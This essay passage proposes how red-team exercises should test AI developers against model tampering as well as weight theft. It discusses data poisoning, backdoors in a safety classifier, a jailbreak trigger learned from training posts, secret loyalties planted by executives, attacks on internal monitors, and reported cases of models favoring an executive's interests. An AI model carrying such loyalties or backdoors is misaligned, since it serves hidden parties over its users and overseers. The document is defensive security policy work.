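Suppose a 90-day training run costs $90 million, and the red team adds marked text to the training data on day 10. On day 80, the developer finds that the model has learned the marker and that further training can't remove it. Going back to the day 10 checkpoint would lose 70 days of work and $70 million. If the marker has vanished by day 80, the developer loses nothing, but the result is weak evidence about what a real attacker could do, because a real attacker could have used more poison or a more durable backdoor.

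A cheaper method is to copy a checkpoint from the real run, train the copy briefly on marked data and then put it through the usual post-training. The real model never learns from the marked text. If the copy is trained on 1% as much data as pre-training uses, the test costs about 1% as much as pre-training, plus the cost of post-training. But if the copy comes from late in the run, the effect of the marked data has less time to fade than that of poison added at the start, so the test may exaggerate how well early poison survives.

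Under IFP's schedule for its pilot, red teams would begin poisoning data on day 60 and demonstrate the results "on released models" by day 180. That phrase could mean that the teams would poison their own copies of published models, which would avoid harming a model in use and show that the attack works, but not that it gets past a developer's filters. It could also mean that they would poison a model before its release, in which case customers would be using the marked version.

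### Safety rules for the exercise

#### Who knows

The defenders in Eligible Receiver 97 had no warning, as shown by the title of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for No-Notice Interoperability Exercise* (1997). IFP instead plans a scheduled exercise for which both sides would prepare. This would give them better practice but make the test less realistic.

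A company has to consent to the test, so somebody there must know about it. The board could agree to a six-month window without learning the date, and leave the details to a small control group like those used in European bank tests. The group needs someone with the power to hold back a release. It shouldn't consist entirely of senior executives, because the test may need to cover tampering by them too.

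The referee should also have a contact in law enforcement. Martelle describes memos on Eligible Receiver 97 about how hard it was to tell crime from a directed attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. AI developers who discover a red team might reasonably call the FBI or shut down a cluster.

#### Keeping markers out of released models

Blocking marked files by their hashes wouldn't block models trained on them, because those models have different hashes. The control group therefore has to trace everything derived from each marked file and check every release candidate for the marker. Marked models also shouldn't generate training data for other models, because the group would then have to trace those models too.

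The release staff shouldn't see these checks. The referee should record the staff's decision before the control group blocks the model, so that the safeguard protects customers without changing the result.

#### Checking that everything is back as it was

Before the test, the developer should store clean copies of the model offline and practise restoring from them. Afterwards, someone outside the red team should confirm that the original files have been restored and that the team's accounts and tools have been removed.

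The independent checker should compare every covered file with its hash from before the test, including files the red team says it never touched, because a team member could have made a change and left it out of the team's record. The checker has to rely on provenance records for datasets and checkpoints that the developer has legitimately changed since the hashes were taken. If those records are poor, the developer may end the test less sure of its models than it was at the start, which is a good reason to fix the records first.

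#### Who may stop the test

Banerjee and Aarne do not say who could stop a test. The safest rule would let the red team's leader, the control group and the referee each stop it alone, and require all of them to agree before it resumes. Some events should stop it automatically, such as signs of a real intruder or a marked model on its way to customers. A test that stops early should count as indeterminate unless the completed trials are enough for a verdict.

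#### What to publish

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results so that they don't help attackers, and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. A pilot with one or two participants will give them little anonymity. IFP would publish declassified summaries of its surveys of attacks and defences after 180 days.

Eligible Receiver 97 shows how secrecy can limit what people learn from a test. The red team's leader and a colleague had hoped to use the exercise to teach people how vulnerable they were. Martelle found that the leader had filed the request that made eight of its documents public, and that more than 20 years later the government still hadn't declassified everything. A tampering test could avoid this secrecy if the government decided beforehand to publish the scope, the assumed attacker, the number of changes made and caught, and the verdict. It could still keep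 the routes of attack secret, and delay publication until the developer has closed them.

### Government and independent tests since 2025

The US government already tests unreleased models, but public accounts of this work are mainly about what the models can do. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release and researches AI security under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports a focus on "demonstrable risks", such as the use of models to attack American infrastructure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability. A government could know that a model can break into other systems without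 knowing whether somebody could alter that model.

Some independent tests have examined developers' own defences. In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

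## Should tampering fail a site as theft does?

Undetected tampering should be grounds for failing a site in a security test, because an altered model can do serious harm even if nobody steals its weights. But theft and tampering need separate verdicts, since the defences differ and testers can measure protection against theft much more reliably than protection against tampering.

### The case for equal treatment

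Several people who work on AI security consider theft and tampering together. Nevo's national programme would cover both, and Banerjee and Aarne want a single standard for both. In an essay before their report, Banerjee argued that even perfect protection against theft would not be enough. None of them proposes a rule for failing a site, but their arguments support failing one for tampering as well as theft.

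Tampering with a model can affect everyone who relies on it, whereas a thief gets a copy. Many people rely on these models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a figure that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes models that serve millions of military personnel on classified networks. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives poison a coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs into American software. By the time the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell safe code from unsafe, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

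An altered model can also do harm before its developer releases it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft largely with companies close to automating AI research in mind. At these companies, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does internally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps to build, until one of them ends up in a military system. Theft does not have this effect, because copying a model leaves the original and its successors unchanged.

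The 2028 scenario probably exaggerates what a simple backdoor could do, as Banerjee acknowledges. A backdoor that activates in all American code would show up often, so testers might well find it before release. One that activates only on an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase. Operatives could plant the phrase in systems they had already broken into, but they would then gain less from the backdoor. Customers can limit the damage by buying models from several developers and using them to check each other, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

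Theft can be as damaging as tampering. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that China could use stolen models to strengthen its military, find unknown software flaws and speed up its own AI research. Severity alone is not a good reason to leave either attack out of a test.

### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

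A developer can replace an altered model with a clean backup but can never be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen one. This is a good reason to treat theft as worse than tampering that the developer catches quickly.

But the developer has to notice the change first, and restoring the model doesn't undo what it did in the meantime. Suppose customers accept 10,000 pieces of code a day from an altered coding agent. Loading the backup takes equally long whenever the developer finds the change, but customers would have 10,000 pieces to check after one day and about 2.7 million after nine months.

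Sometimes the developer has no clean version of the model to restore. If the poisoning happened early in training, every later checkpoint may carry the backdoor. The agenda on secret loyalties lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open research question, so the developer might have to repeat months of training.

The advantage a thief gains also fades. The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI in 2025. By those estimates, a stolen copy of the best American model would have saved Chinese developers less than a year. But a model that can help terrorists build a weapon stays dangerous however old it is.

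Tampering is easier to reverse than theft, which is a reason to score how quickly a developer finds a change, but not to ignore changes it never finds. A developer that catches an altered checkpoint before using it has little to undo and should pass.

### Theft is the likelier attack

Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present. They reason that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They still rank states as the attackers most likely to tamper with AI. The two judgements are compatible because the concession covers only sabotage, which means making models worse, while the ranking also covers subversion and compares states only with other possible tamperers.

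*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says the risk of sabotage is likely to rise as AI becomes central to weapons and their development. That may already be happening, since the paper reports that frontier models now support military targeting.

The public evidence on China's motives points mainly to theft. The Cipher Brief calls theft of unreleased models "the real risk" and treats sabotage as a second one. For theft, it cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets. For sabotage, it cites a laboratory demonstration that models can hide malicious behaviour, which shows the attack is possible but not that China intends it.

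But states do sabotage each other's technology, and Banerjee gives two examples. In Operation Merlin, the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee knows of no other successful operations but points out that the best ones would remain secret, so the total number is unknown. Both known operations targeted Iran's nuclear programme, so they are better evidence of what a state might do to a military AI system than to a commercial chatbot.

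Criminals have less reason to tamper. According to Banerjee and Aarne, stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better and takes less skill.

Theft is probably more likely than tampering today, and a government could reasonably spend most of a test's budget on it. But if theft were ten times as likely as tampering and a tenth as harmful, the expected damage would be the same. Nobody has reliable figures for the likelihood or harm of either attack, so there is no good basis for giving tampering no weight.

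### A theft test covers the same break-in

Both kinds of intruder may have to steal a password or get past a guard, so a theft test provides some evidence about tampering. Once inside, however, a thief needs permission to read the weights, and a tamperer needs permission to write to something that shapes the model. Developers can grant these permissions separately, for example like this:

| Who has access | Can read the weights | Can change the model | Would a theft test cover the danger? |
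|---|---|---|---|
| Server that runs a released model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training engineer | Yes | Yes | Only the danger of copying |
| Engineer who maintains data filters | No | Yes, by weakening the filters | No |
| Outside data supplier | No | Yes, through the examples it sends | No |

A site could pass a theft test even after losing control of its computers. Thiergart and colleagues intend the SL5 limit on outgoing data to stop the weights from leaving even if other security measures fail. If the limit works, a red team could take over the machines behind it and still not get the weights out. The site would pass the test, although the team might have been able to alter the model.

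Attackers may also want to tamper with models that aren't worth stealing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples planted a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content. The classifier's general reliability fell so little that a red team could miss the change. A theft test that focused on the most valuable weights would leave out this classifier.

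### Tampering has no clear boundary

A model can behave as if someone had tampered with it when nobody has. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests in which eight frontier models worked for a company and reported to its chief executive. The results suggest that the models favoured investments that served the executive's personal incentives, though the executive's pay had no direct bearing on the investments' merits. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

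Grok 4 also had what looked like a backdoor. Banerjee reports that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safety restrictions, because it had trained on posts from X full of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak prompts. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny meant to poison the model.

Verdicts would be arbitrary if the referee had to infer tampering from suspicious behaviour like this. In a planned test, though, the red team makes a specific change that the developer's approval process has not authorised, and the sealed record shows what it was. The government only has to list beforehand which systems the test covers, including whether a chatbot's standing instructions count.

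Theft has unclear cases too. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that DeepSeek trained a model on outputs from ChatGPT. People can argue about whether that counts as stealing a model, but testers can still agree that copying a particular file off the site is a failure.

The boundary between tampering and legitimate control of a model matters more after a real incident than in a test. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media platforms already enforce editorial policies, and that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is blurred even among people. They also know of no case that settles whether the main US computer crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. A tampering test can't resolve either question, but it doesn't need to.

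### Poisoned public data lies outside the site

A site's security arguably bears some blame when the developer trains on poisoned public data. The attacker doesn't have to break in, but the developer decides to collect the data and train on it. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components, because both can carry an attack from further up the supply chain. If a site installed a rigged chip without inspecting it, most people would call that a security failure, even though the chip was rigged elsewhere.

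The comparison is limited because the developer cannot inspect data for poison as reliably as it can inspect many hardware components. It is also unclear how much harm attackers have done by poisoning data. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In one preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost entirely on narrow topics with few reliable sources. The researchers thought the chatbots had probably picked up these sites through web search because they found little else.

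It seems fair to hold a site responsible for the checks it can carry out. The site should fail if staff let data bypass the screening, or if the filter misses poison it is supposed to catch. If the red team uses poison that no known filter detects, the referee should report that the poison got through but not fail the site. The same rule can apply to data from paid suppliers, though the developer can also require them to document where each dataset came from.

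### When the tamperer runs the company

Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger from secret loyalties comes from senior executives at AI companies, ahead of foreign adversaries. An executive may have the permissions needed to alter a model, or be able to demand them. If AI agents do most of the development work, the executive could order the agents to plant a secret loyalty without any other person knowing. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

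This is awkward for testers, because a company usually takes part only if its leaders agree. An executive who intends to tamper with a model could welcome the test, behave impeccably while it lasted and remove the safeguards afterwards. Still, a red team with the executive's permissions could learn several useful things:

- whether one person can change a checkpoint, a dataset or the training code alone
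- whether the logs go somewhere the executive cannot edit them
- whether AI agents refuse an order to plant a loyalty
- whether staff refuse or report an order to switch off monitoring for a training run

The result for staff is the least reliable, because people who suspect a test may be braver than they would be if their jobs were at risk.

Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among teams. One team could write the rules for how a model should behave, another could turn them into training data, and a third could train the model. They also want more than one person to review all the code, but acknowledge that two people could conspire. The red team should therefore also play an executive who has one willing accomplice.

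A test run with the executive's consent can't show whether the safeguards will stay in place. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but they think one person couldn't remove others, such as government oversight. They also suggest that some leaders would abuse their power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would help.

The red team should therefore use the executive's authority to try to switch off each safeguard. A safeguard should count as independent only if removing it requires the agreement of someone the executive cannot dismiss, or at least alerts that person. The government could make the test a condition of a contract, so that testing depends less on the executive's goodwill. It could also return unannounced to check that the safeguards still work.

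The referee should report the most senior role that the controls held against. Knowing that they held against any single engineer but not against the chief executive is more useful than knowing only that the site failed. Until some company has shown that it can stop its own chief executive from tampering, the referee should publish a site's failure to do so but not fail the site for it.

### How far the sceptics are right

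Much of the alarm about tampering concerns a model that secretly schemes for someone, and nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can create one. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planting such a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult because it would take so much technical work. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that the attacker has to get the model to adopt someone's interests as a goal, which may require far more poisoned data than teaching it to write a particular line of insecure code. Lamerton and Roger built the first deliberate secret loyalties, but these were narrow, and the models were small.

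Banerjee's case for worrying about more sophisticated loyalties assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition, and that it is difficult to prove the model has it. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. They may not both remain true, because the science that makes training more predictable could also help auditors recognise its effects. But Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over the technical work of planting loyalties, which would remove one of the main obstacles.

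The sceptics are right that a test shouldn't fail a site for lacking a defence against something nobody has built. But it should still cover swapped checkpoints and simple backdoors, which attackers can already produce. A site that catches those has not shown that it could catch a scheming model, and the government shouldn't let it advertise the result as if it had.

### Four ways to combine the results

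Suppose a red team tries ten times to steal a model, and the site stops every attempt. The team also alters ten checkpoints. The developer finds nine of the changes but declares the tenth checkpoint sound, and its staff release it. To keep the test safe, the control group intercepts the model before it reaches customers. Four possible rules give this site different results:

| Rule | Result for this site | Main weakness |
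|---|---|---|
| One verdict, which either attack can fail | Fail | Hides the fact that the site protected its weights |
| Two separate verdicts | Pass on theft, fail on tampering | Somebody has to decide what each verdict permits |
| Tampering reported as a finding until methods mature | Pass, with a published finding | Gives the developer little reason to fix the problem |
| Tampering as a failure only at SL4 and SL5 | Pass at SL3, fail at SL4 or SL5 | Excuses SL3 sites from guarding against their own insiders |

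A single verdict is simple and suits a customer who needs protection against both theft and tampering. But a site that failed only on tampering would get the same result as one whose weights were stolen. A developer that expected to fail on tampering would also have less reason to improve its defences against theft, because it would fail anyway.

Giving separate verdicts on theft and tampering avoids both problems. A military customer could require a site to pass both, while a regulator worried about terrorists obtaining a model could look first at the theft verdict. Companies might advertise only the favorable verdict, so the government should publish the two together.

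Reporting tampering only as a finding would be fair where nobody knows how to detect the attack, but too lenient towards a developer that skipped an easy check. Banerjee suspects that developers may be moving too fast to look for obvious damage in their saved checkpoints, even though they have the information to find it. Nevo points out that a company puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. A finding without consequences would do little to reduce that disadvantage. Applying this rule "until methods mature" could also mean applying it indefinitely, unless the government sets a date for reviewing it.

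Banerjee and Aarne would write the SL3 protections for integrity first, which makes more sense than failing sites for tampering only at higher levels. The argument for waiting is that states are the most likely tamperers, and SL4 and SL5 are the levels meant to stop most of them. But SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, who may already have the access they need. A lower-level site can check hashes and require two people to approve a change, and higher levels can add defences against subtler attacks.

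It is therefore best to give separate verdicts on theft and tampering, and at first to fail sites only for tampering that existing checks can catch. If the red team swapped the tenth checkpoint after staff had approved the original, the site should fail, because comparing hashes would have exposed the swap. If the team poisoned the training data in a way that no known method detects, the referee should report a finding rather than fail the site.

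The government also has to decide how many misses to allow. One stolen copy is enough to fail a site on theft, and one missed file swap should be enough too, because a working hash check catches every swap. For harder attacks, allowing no misses would penalize developers who agreed to longer tests. A developer that misses 5% of changes has a 40% chance of missing at least one in a test of ten independent changes, but a 95% chance in a test of 59. The government should therefore set the number of changes and the number of permitted misses together.

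Failing on tampering can count as much as failing on theft but have different consequences. A site that fails on theft shouldn't hold a dangerous model until it has fixed its defences. A site that fails only on tampering can keep the weights, but it shouldn't release models or train new ones through the affected part of its pipeline until it has passed another test.
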